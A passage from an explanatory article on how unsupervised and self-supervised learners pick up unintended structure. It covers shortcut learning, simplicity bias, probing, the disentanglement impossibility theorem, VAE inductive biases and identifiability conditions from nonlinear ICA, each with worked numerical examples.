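# Steering unsupervised learners toward intended structure with hand-crafted features and inductive bias

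## What unsupervised learners are and how they pick up the wrong pattern

In unsupervised learning, a model learns from data that nobody has labelled. A supervised image classifier trains on photographs that people have tagged "cow" or "camel", while an unsupervised learner gets only the photographs and trains by compressing them, filling in parts that its designer has hidden, or predicting what comes next. The term here includes self-supervised learners, which make their own prediction task from the data, such as a language model that learns by predicting the next word.

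Training without labels saves money and avoids tying the model to a single task. But the training objective doesn't specify which patterns the designer cares about. A model trained on medical scans could do well on its objective by encoding the make of the scanner, and be useless for finding tumours. Designers therefore have to steer these models by other means.

Most of these models contain an encoder, a network that turns an input into a short list of numbers called the latent variables, or the representation. Many also have a decoder, which turns the latent variables back into an input. The designer hopes the latent variables will capture the intended structure, meaning the factors of the data that matter for the planned use, such as what an object is or where it stands. Other factors that vary in the data, such as lighting, are called nuisances.

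Training objectives for unsupervised learners fall into three main families:

- A reconstruction objective rewards recovering the input, or a hidden part of it, from the latent variables.
- A contrastive objective pulls the latent variables of matched inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. The matched inputs are often two altered copies of one photograph, and the alterations, such as cropping or recolouring, go by the name of augmentations.
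- A joint-embedding predictive objective (JEPA) rewards predicting the latent variables of a hidden or future input, not the input itself.

### A worked example: brightness and shape

In a hypothetical set of photographs, only brightness and shape vary. Each is measured as a number with mean zero, and the two vary independently. Brightness has variance 9 and shape has variance 1. The designer wants the encoder to capture shape. The encoder can keep only one number per photograph, the decoder must reconstruct both measurements from that number, and the training loss is the average squared error.

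If the encoder keeps only brightness, the decoder rebuilds brightness exactly. It has no information about shape, so the best it can do is output the mean, which leaves an error equal to the variance of shape, 1. If the encoder keeps only shape, the error is the variance of brightness, 9. If it keeps the sum of the two, the decoder can recover each of them roughly.

| What the one number holds | Error in brightness | Error in shape | Total |
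|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness plus shape | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Shape | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With a linear encoder and decoder, no mixture of brightness and shape does better than brightness alone, so the learner keeps brightness, which is the optimal solution under its training objective. Longer training or a million more photographs would not change this, because the variances would stay the same. The designer could add a second latent variable to make room for both factors, or multiply the shape measurement by four before training. Multiplying by four would raise the variance of shape to 16, and the same learner would then keep shape.

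Real images have many more factors, but the same tendency appears. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, note that penalising errors in reconstructing the input guides a model to the features that explain most of the variance, which are often not the ones useful for later tasks. They also prove that, for linear models whose inputs mix useful components with irrelevant noise, a model trained with labels comes to ignore the noise as the sample grows, whatever augmentations the designer uses. Without labels, a larger sample achieves this only if the augmentations also vary the irrelevant components enough. For supervised networks, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that more data can move a learner from a simple misleading feature to a complex one, once the gain in predicting the labels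 justifies the extra complexity.

### What "spurious" means when there are no labels

Most writing on misleading patterns assumes that the data has labels. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), defines its subject as correlations between labels and nonessential features of the input, such as the background. That definition doesn't apply when there are no labels. Brightness in the example above is a true fact about each photograph rather than a false clue, and somebody checking camera exposure would want exactly the representation the learner produced.

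The term "spurious correlation" has no single agreed meaning, even for labelled data. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how 287 machine-learning papers use it. Only 12 relied on a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers) or because it is irrelevant to the task (104). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer intended. This seems the only reading left for unlabelled data, where a spurious correlation is a regularity that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended use, and may not hold elsewhere. An impossibility theorem makes precise why such regularities cannot be identified from the data alone.

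### Shortcuts and inductive bias

A shortcut is a nuisance or spurious correlation that lets a learner do well on its training objective without learning the intended structure. The idea became prominent through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between object and position, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

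At least three rules fit those training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A learner's inductive bias is whatever, other than the data, makes it favour one rule over the others. The network in the experiment was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not use the position shortcut, so it would learn a different rule from the same pictures and labels.

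Most of their examples and most of the later evidence involve supervised classifiers, but unsupervised learners have a version of the problem too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal data look like and flag whatever departs from it. It found widespread cases of detectors reaching correct answers from the wrong features. The problem came more from the models than from the data, because the models' structure prevented them from detecting the relevant features no matter how many examples they had.

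### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, a frequently discussed inductive bias, is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) observes that the literature uses several measures of "simple" that are not equivalent. Results about simplicity bias therefore do not always concern the same thing.

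The sharpest recent theorem about shortcuts covers only supervised learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs made of *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither helps alone. The third coordinate agrees with the label in most examples (the majority group) and disagrees in the rest (the minority). A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. The network then classifies the majority by a wide margin, and the growth of the intended feature slows to almost nothing. If the minority's share of the examples shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as *d* grows. This happens even with about as much data as the network would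 need to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. The result depends on that extreme correlation between the third coordinate and the label. In simulations with a larger minority, some neurons later learned the intended rule, though the network also kept the shortcut.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) analyses denoisers, unsupervised learners trained to remove noise added to the data. The paper uses artificial inputs that look like plain Gaussian noise in every direction but two. One direction has larger variance, which shows up in pairwise correlations between coordinates. The other has ordinary variance but a non-Gaussian distribution, which shows up only in higher-order statistics. A minimal denoiser needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the dimension *d* to find the first direction, and at least on the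 order of *d*³ to find the second. Ignoring constants, with *d* = 100 that is a hundred samples against a million. If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, however, the second can take nearly as few samples as the first.

Bardone and colleagues saw the same order when they trained a full-sized denoising network on small greyscale photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network did no better on real photographs than on random images with the same mean and covariance, which means it was using only brightness patterns and pairwise pixel correlations. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that supervised image classifiers also learn pairwise correlations before the information that encodes edges. Language models similarly seem to learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs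 early. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which reviews the language-model evidence, cautions that the underlying bias may be towards patterns that are frequent in the data, which may just happen to be simple.

Simplicity bias differs from the problem in the brightness example, where the learner had too little room and brightness was the best possible answer however long it trained. Simplicity bias affects what a learner picks up first, and a network with enough room, data and time may go on to learn the rest. The bias doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since the simple feature is sometimes the intended one.

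### How to judge a representation

The training loss cannot show whether the learner found the intended structure. In the example, the unwanted representation scored 1 and the wanted one 9. Researchers therefore examine the latent variables, usually with a probe. They freeze the encoder and train a small model, typically a linear classifier, to predict some factor from the latent variables. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, the latent variables encode that factor in a form that is easy to extract.

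Probes can take shortcuts too. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, showed this with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a 0 always appeared with one kind of vehicle and a 1 with another, so the easy digit was enough to tell the two classes apart. They then tested whether each representation also encoded the vehicle. Probes trained on shuffled pairs identified it with 86.1% accuracy for self-supervised methods, 79.9% for autoencoders (which learn by reconstruction) and 51.5% for a supervised network, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on the original pairs reached about 51% for all three. So the unsupervised representations encoded the vehicle, but a standard probe would have missed it.

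This result is encouraging for unsupervised learning, because an objective that rewards describing the whole input somewhat favours encoding both halves. But the advantage did not hold for shape in a second test by Shi and colleagues, where colour was perfectly correlated with shape during training. The autoencoders' latent variables predicted colour with 99.9% accuracy but shape with only 52.5%, while those of the self-supervised models predicted shape with 82.7% accuracy.

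*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) examines why a probe would favour the easy feature. Linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, and a factor with high variance needs only a small weight to have a large effect. If the latent variables held both brightness and shape, with variances of 9 and 1 respectively, relying on shape would incur nine times the penalty of relying equally on brightness. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the latent variables so that every direction has the same variance. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. On a text benchmark it made no significant difference. The probed networks were trained with supervision, so the gain may not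 fully carry over to unsupervised ones.

Accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst is a second standard check. Researchers split the test data by both the target and the suspected shortcut, then report the lowest accuracy among the resulting groups. For Waterbirds, there are four groups, one for each type of bird on each background. Average accuracy can hide complete failure on a group. If 10% of the examples run against the shortcut, a model that relies only on the shortcut still scores 90% overall but 0% on those examples.

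The third check is a test on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training set. An ordinary test set contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so it cannot expose them. Somebody still has to choose the shift, and as Bell and Wang point out, no correlation survives every conceivable one. A representation can also be stable under a shift and still not be very good. On satellite images, Shi and colleagues found that the supervised network's accuracy fell by 37.7 points when it moved to new data, against 9.1 for the self-supervised methods and 5.0 for the autoencoders. Yet on the worst-served group of those new images, the supervised network was still the most accurate, at 35.6% against 29.6% for the self-supervised methods and 22.8% for the autoencoders.

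### Where a designer can intervene

- The input: remove or disguise a misleading cue before training.
- The prediction target: have the model predict a hand-crafted feature, meaning a quantity computed from the input by a fixed rule that a person designed, in place of raw pixels or sound.
- The reconstruction loss: change how much each kind of error counts, so that a small but important factor is worth encoding.
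- The architecture: limit what the latent variables can hold, or which patterns the network can use at all.
- The training pairs: choose augmentations and matched inputs that differ in the nuisance and agree in the intended structure.
- Prediction over time: set up the task so that an unchanging background is not enough to predict the future.
- The optimiser: change the order in which features arrive. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes simple linear networks in which ordinary gradient descent learns the largest components of the data one by one, while a spectral variant learns them all at the same speed, possibly at the cost of relying more on spurious features.

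## Why unlabelled data cannot show which structure is intended

Even with unlimited unlabelled photographs and a network large enough to encode every factor in them, a learner could miss the intended structure, because many sets of latent variables account for the same photographs equally well. Neither limited capacity nor a bias that only delays complex features could explain this failure.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a strong version of this claim for disentanglement. The goal of disentanglement is to give each factor its own latent variable, so that a change in one factor, such as the size of an object, changes only one latent variable. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, but the theorem needs only this basic idea.

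### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns data that arise in two steps. First, several factors take random values, either in the world or in a rendering program, and these values form a vector *z*. Then a process *g* turns *z* into an observation *x*, such as an image, and the learner sees only *x*.

If there are at least two factors, and they are independent and have a probability density, then infinitely many invertible functions *f* exist with both of these properties:

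- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*.
- Every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*. (Formally, all the partial derivatives of *f* are nonzero almost everywhere.)

Suppose a second process receives *u* = *f*(*z*), undoes *f*, and applies *g*. It produces the same distribution of images as the first process, but from factors that thoroughly mix the original ones. A learner whose latent variables match *z* one by one is perfectly disentangled if the first process made the data, but completely entangled if the second did. Because the distribution is the same either way, no learner trained only on images can match the true factors in both cases.

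### Two normal factors

The simplest case needs only a rotation. Let *z*₁ be the brightness of a photograph and *z*₂ the size of the object in it, and let both be independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two mixtures:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

Both mixtures are normal with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So the pair (*u*₁, *u*₂) has the same distribution as (*z*₁, *z*₂). Geometrically, the mixtures turn the axes by 45° and flip one of them, which doesn't change the shape of a round cloud of points.

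| Photograph | Brightness *z*₁ | Size *z*₂ | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, large object | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Bright, small object | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Dark, large object | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

One decoder could take brightness and size and draw the photograph. Another could take *u*₁ and *u*₂, recover brightness and size by computing (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2, and draw the same photograph. Both decoders fit the data perfectly. But a designer who raised *u*₁ alone would make the object both brighter and larger. One who deleted *u*₁ to remove brightness would keep half the information about brightness and lose half the information about size.

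### Extending the proof to other distributions

A rotation works here because the normal cloud is round. Two uniform factors fill a square, and a rotated square is a different shape. Locatello and colleagues get around this by turning any independent factors into normal ones first:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, using its own cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
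2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile. The factors are now independent standard normal variables.
3. Rotate them with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, so that every output mixes every input. The result is still a set of independent standard normal variables.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The matching normal values are 1.28 and 0. Both of the mixtures above then equal 0.91, which converts back to a percentile of 0.82, so the point (0.9, 0.5) moves to (0.82, 0.82). The procedure moves nearly every point in the square but leaves the square evenly filled. Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each factor separately, so all the mixing comes from step 3. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many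 functions *f*.

The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also allows arbitrary data-generating processes, whereas real ones may have structure that a learner can exploit. The theorem rules out only success without assumptions. The model needs a bias that selects one of the equivalent solutions, and the data must be such that this solution is the intended one.

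Even a learner that perfectly separated brightness from size could not determine which is the nuisance variable, because that depends on the designer's purpose.

### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

Most work on disentanglement uses some form of variational autoencoder (VAE). For each input, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent variable. During training, the model draws a random value from each of these normal distributions and passes the values to the decoder. With squared error for the reconstruction, the loss for one input is

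‖reconstruction − input‖² + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

where the sum runs over the latent variables. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed prior, here the standard normal. In general form, a VAE maximises the expected value of log *p*(*x*|*z*) minus the KL divergence between *q*(*z*|*x*) and *p*(*z*), where *q* is the encoder's distribution and *p*(*z*) the prior. This quantity is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

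The KL term penalizes information in the latent variables. A latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input is pure noise and adds no penalty. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a fairly precise value and adds a penalty of about 2.3. Greater precision lowers the total loss only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually above 1. With β = 4, the same latent variable adds about 9.2 to the loss, which pushes the model to encode less information. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence among the latent variables, while two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between these variables towards zero. But independence alone cannot select the right factors, because the mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂ are exactly as independent as brightness and size.

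### How much the choice of method matters

Locatello and colleagues also tested six of these methods, training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of fairly simple images with known factors. They ran each method with six regularisation strengths (β, for the β-VAE) and 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the network's initial weights. They scored how well each model had separated the factors.

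On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with a bad setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed.

A designer cannot train 50 models and pick the best, because scoring them requires the true factors, which are unavailable in a truly unsupervised problem. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Reusing the settings that scored best on one dataset helped little on another. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, those settings matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the score also changed, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

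Better-separated representations also did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. This negative result is weaker than the others because few of the models separated the factors well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets. It reached the same conclusions and added that the scores measure systematically different notions of disentanglement.

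### Why these models often separate factors anyway

If VAE training favoured no rotation of the latent variables over any other, the model would end up with an arbitrary one and rarely separate the factors a person would name. Some runs separate them much better than that. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) still described the cause as unknown. β limits how much information the latent variables can hold, but that does not obviously make them line up with those factors.

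Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to the diagonal posterior, a computational convenience in which the encoder outputs a separate variance for each latent variable and no covariances. They confirmed that, with a standard normal prior, the general VAE objective has the same value for every rotation of the latent variables. But the diagonal posterior used in practice makes the random noise independent along each latent axis, so the loss depends on the direction of the axes.

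In their worked example, a linear decoder turns two latent variables, *a* and *b*, into three outputs: 4*a* + *b*, −3*a* + *b* and 5*a* − *b*. Noise in *a* affects the outputs much more than noise in *b*. With noise variances *A* and *B*, the expected squared error from noise is 50*A* + 3*B*, since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The KL term limits the total precision of the latents, which fixes the product *AB*; let it be 1. The error is then smallest when *b* has much more noise than *a*, and its minimum is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5.

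If the latent variables are rotated by 45° and the decoder undoes the rotation, the outputs without noise are the same as before. With noise, the error becomes 30.5*A* + 22.5*B*, and the best split gives 52.4, more than twice the error before the rotation. Both latent variables now affect the outputs strongly, so noise in either one adds a lot of error. The loss is therefore lowest when the axes differ as much as possible in their influence on the output.

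Similarly, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version of this for nonlinear decoders, in which minimising the error from noise makes the effects of small changes in different latent variables orthogonal. The proof assumes that the model either encodes each latent variable precisely or ignores it, which held for over 90% of training time in their experiments.

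They also removed the supposed cause by letting the encoder output covariances as well. The β-VAE's disentanglement score on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes, then fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09. On a synthetic linear task, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71, the same as the plain autoencoder's.

The success of these models therefore depends on variance, as did the failure in the earlier example of brightness and shape. If both had variance 9, keeping brightness, shape or their sum would leave the same total error of 9, so minimising reconstruction loss would not select one over the others. Differences in variance can break a tie between equivalent solutions, but they are a property of the data and may not match what the designer wants.

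### Small changes that remove the effect

A VAE should then separate factors only when they happen to line up with its preferred directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this by altering the images slightly while leaving the factors unchanged. They trained several β-VAEs and selected the ones that separated the factors best and worst. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, computed from that image's true factors, so that the worst model's latent variables became better for reconstructing the images and the best model's became worse. Finally, they trained models from scratch on the altered images.

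They scored the results by the mutual information gap. For each factor, this is the difference between the information carried by the most informative latent variable and that carried by the second most informative, as a share of the total. A score of 1 means that each factor is held by a single latent variable. The table gives average scores on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, along with a control in which they added random noise of the same maximum size.

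| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every VAE lost most of its score, and retuning brought back only part of it. PCL, a contrastive method that uses dependence over time, was unaffected, so the altered images still contained what a learner needs to separate the factors. SlowVAE's drop is more surprising, because it also uses dependence over time and its designers had proved that it can identify the true factors. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that in practice its success still depended on the convenient structure of the images.

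The researchers designed these alterations to defeat VAEs, so the experiment does not show that ordinary data would also defeat them. The control was also less clear-cut on dSprites, where random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, while the designed alteration lowered it to 0.07. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure. Still, the test suggests that high scores on these benchmarks reflect the images as much as the learning method.

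### When the factors are correlated

The benchmarks are also convenient because their makers varied each factor independently. In real data, factors are often correlated. Taller people tend to have longer feet, so a learner that sees only photographs of people might encode both as a single "size". *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) examined such cases in 4,260 trained models.

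They first proved that when the true factors are correlated, an entangled model can fit the data better than a disentangled one, instead of only equally well. The proof assumes that the model's prior treats its latent variables as independent, as the standard VAE prior does, and that a smooth, invertible map can turn this prior into the distribution of the true factors. The model can then match the true distribution of the data only if its latent variables are entangled. For example, a model with one latent variable for height and another for foot length would generate too many tall people with tiny feet, which would lower its likelihood.

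A model can fit its prior better by mixing correlated factors. For example, height and foot length might be jointly normal, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum divided by √2 then has variance 1.8, their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.2, and the two are independent. After rescaling, these mixtures fit the prior perfectly, while height and foot length do not. Training for likelihood therefore favours latent variables that encode the spurious correlation.

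Träuble and colleagues made object size and viewing angle correlate in Shapes3D and measured how hard the two were to tell apart in the latent variables. This entanglement score averaged 0.08 without correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation strengthened, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. In strongly correlated cases, one latent variable typically followed the common trend and another followed departures from it, much like the sum and difference above. The effect was smaller on two other datasets. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on images of a robot arm. Standard disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem because they average over all factors.

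The entangled models still contained the information. One that the researchers examined closely could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. A little supervision could therefore improve the results substantially. With labels for 100 images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, a linear correction reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17 in the most correlated case. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

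### What restores identifiability

A model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together determine its latent variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that independence is too weak an assumption to make a model identifiable. Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixed signals, have spent decades working out which assumptions would be enough.

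In linear ICA, each observed signal is a weighted sum of the sources, as when several microphones record several speakers. The sources are identifiable if they are not normally distributed. Take two independent sources, each uniform between −1 and 1. When the mixture (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 is at its maximum, both sources equal 1, so (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 must be 0. The two mixtures are therefore dependent, and a learner that looks for independent components can reject them. The impossibility theorem also applies to uniform factors, but the *f* it uses for them is nonlinear, so the assumption of linear mixing excludes it.

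The linearity assumption need not hold exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) studies mixing that is linear apart from a small nonlinear disturbance, and recovers the guarantee for linear mixing as the disturbance shrinks to zero. It also points out that practical algorithms usually need a stronger condition on the sources than not being normally distributed.

Cameras and most other sensors mix factors in very nonlinear ways. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many solutions give independent components when the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from this result. The best-known remedy is to observe something else alongside each input *x*. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018)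 calls this an auxiliary variable, *u*, which could be the time of a recording or the signal's own past. Its method trains a classifier to tell true pairs of *x* and *u* from pairs with a randomised *u*.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought the idea to VAEs. Their model, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior *p*(*z*) with a prior *p*(*z*|*u*) that changes with *u*. The identifiability theorem assumes the following:

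- For any given value of *u*, the *n* latent variables are independent. Each follows an exponential-family distribution (a broad class that includes the normal) with *k* parameters that depend on *u*.
- The observation is *f*(*z*) plus independent noise, where *f* never maps two different *z* to the same point. The noise must satisfy a mild technical condition, which normal noise does.
- The functions of each latent variable that the parameters multiply, called sufficient statistics, are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent. For a normal distribution with changing mean and variance, these functions are *z* and *z*².
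- There are at least *nk* + 1 values of *u* at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. Formally, the differences between the parameters at one of these values and at the other *nk* form an invertible matrix.

With five latent variables whose means and variances both change, the last condition requires 11 values of *u*. The theorem then determines the sufficient statistics up to an invertible linear transformation. If *k* is at least 2 and some further smoothness conditions hold, the latent variables are determined up to their order and a separate transformation of each. When *k* = 1, this stronger result also requires that the sufficient statistic not be monotonic.

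The normal case from the start of this section shows why *u* helps. Suppose brightness and size both have variance 1 in one group of photographs, while in a second group brightness has variance 4 and size still has variance 1. In the second group, the mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, and a model that requires independence within each group excludes them. If only the means differed between groups, the mixtures would stay independent in both, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that normal latent variables remain mixed in this case.

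The auxiliary variable does not label the intended structure and may take almost no effort to record, but the designer has to choose one that affects every latent variable. If *u* is the city where somebody took a photograph, brightness may well vary with it while the shapes of cups do not. A latent variable with the same distribution at every value of *u* contributes a row of zeros to the matrix, so the last condition fails.

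On synthetic data with five sources and 40 time segments, iVAE achieved a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. The coefficient is the average strength of correlation between each true source and the learned latent variable paired with it, so 1 is a perfect score. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and successful optimisation. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that it covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

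One of their experiments shows that a method with an identifiability proof can still learn a shortcut. Time-contrastive learning, an earlier method with such a proof, trains a classifier to predict which time segment an observation came from. The researchers made synthetic data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. The classifier became accurate without separating the sources, while iVAE, which has to model all the data, still recovered them.

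*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) proves identifiability without auxiliary variables. The proof assumes that the density of the sources has a kink, as the Laplace distribution does at its peak, and that the mixing and its inverse are both real analytic (so smooth that a power series describes them around every point). Roughly, smooth mixing cannot create or erase a kink, so the kinks mark where the original axes lie. The resulting method recovered several interpretable latent variables from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos. Identifiability can also come from stricter limits on the decoder or from matched pairs of augmented inputs.

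### Whether the conditions hold in practice

The theorems require either enough variation across values of *u* or a structural restriction, such as each latent variable affecting only a few outputs. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) describes both as hard to meet in real-world settings and combines them so that each can be weaker.

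Direct tests on real data are rare because researchers seldom know the true factors. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a physical device whose factors they could control. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines through two rotating polarising filters into a camera, and the five factors are the three brightness levels and the two filter angles. They tested three methods from causal representation learning, which tries to recover both the underlying factors and how they influence one another. They varied the factors in the way each method assumes, which left only the physics of the device outside their control.

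All three methods failed to recover the factors consistently:

- A contrastive method, which compares data from before and after interventions on single factors, achieved a mean correlation coefficient of 0.285. On images from a noise-free simulator of the same device it achieved 0.891. Gamella and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the real light source and camera, since the method assumes that the same factors always give exactly the same image.
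- A method that looks for what several views of a scene have in common recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when one of the views was a nearly perfect measurement of the angle. A supervised network with the same architecture could read the angles from the images.
- A method for time series, which receives information about which factor the experimenters changed at each step, failed about equally on real and simulated data.

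Only the first result is clear evidence of a violated assumption. The second and third methods did no better on simulated data, so optimisation, the choice of network or a shortage of data may partly explain their poor results. A method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder problems too, but a method can succeed on it and still fail elsewhere.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used realistic simulations instead of real scenes to get more variety, covering people, falling objects, robots and traffic. On still images from three physics scenes, four methods without access to the true factors had average correlation coefficients between 0.26 and 0.58, compared with 0.99 for a supervised network. On two video scenes, iVAE scored 0.19 and none of the five methods exceeded about 0.25.

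Despite the low scores, three of the four image methods captured most of the information about the true factors. For these three, a regression from all the latent variables together explained between 84% and 97% of the variance in the factors tested, so the factors were present but mixed together. This is partly because two of the three methods are designed to recover factors only as a group.

The third, called Sufficient Change, does aim to separate individual factors, and the data plainly violated its assumptions. It relies on differences between domains, such as camera views, and needs at least 2*n* + 1 domains to separate *n* changing factors, but the scenes had four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough views, the method's score clearly improved. In a separate test on images of people indoors, the method did slightly worse with one room instead of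 four, and much worse when given wrong room labels. With the wrong labels, its latent variables predicted the true factors far less accurately than guessing the average would.

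## Removing misleading cues from the input

The hard part of removing a misleading cue is identifying it. A designer who knows which cue is misleading can often remove it before training, without changing the model or the loss. For example, converting scanned handwriting to pure black and white discards the colour of the paper.

### Colour fringes in the patch-position task

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network on a task that needs no human labels. They cut two 96-by-96-pixel patches from the same photograph, the second from one of the eight positions around the first, and the network had to predict which position it came from. Researchers call this a pretext task because they care about what the network learns from the task rather than its answers. Someone who recognises a cat's ear and nose can easily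 tell which goes above the other, so Doersch and colleagues expected the task to teach the network about objects and their parts.

But a network could also solve the puzzle without recognising anything. The researchers foresaw two ways of doing so:

- Textures and edges often continue from one patch into the next, which shows how the patches fit together. The researchers left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch, between neighbours.
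- A long line, such as a horizon, can cross that gap and still match up on the other side. They therefore shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

A third cue, which they did not foresee, came from the camera. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image ends up a little smaller than the red and blue parts. This separates green from magenta along edges, and the size and direction of the separation depend on where the edge lies in the frame. A network that detects this separation can work out where each patch was in the photograph, and therefore the patches' relative position.

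The researchers noticed the problem when they searched for patches that the network treated as similar. Some matches had different content but came from the same place in the frame. To confirm the cause, they trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

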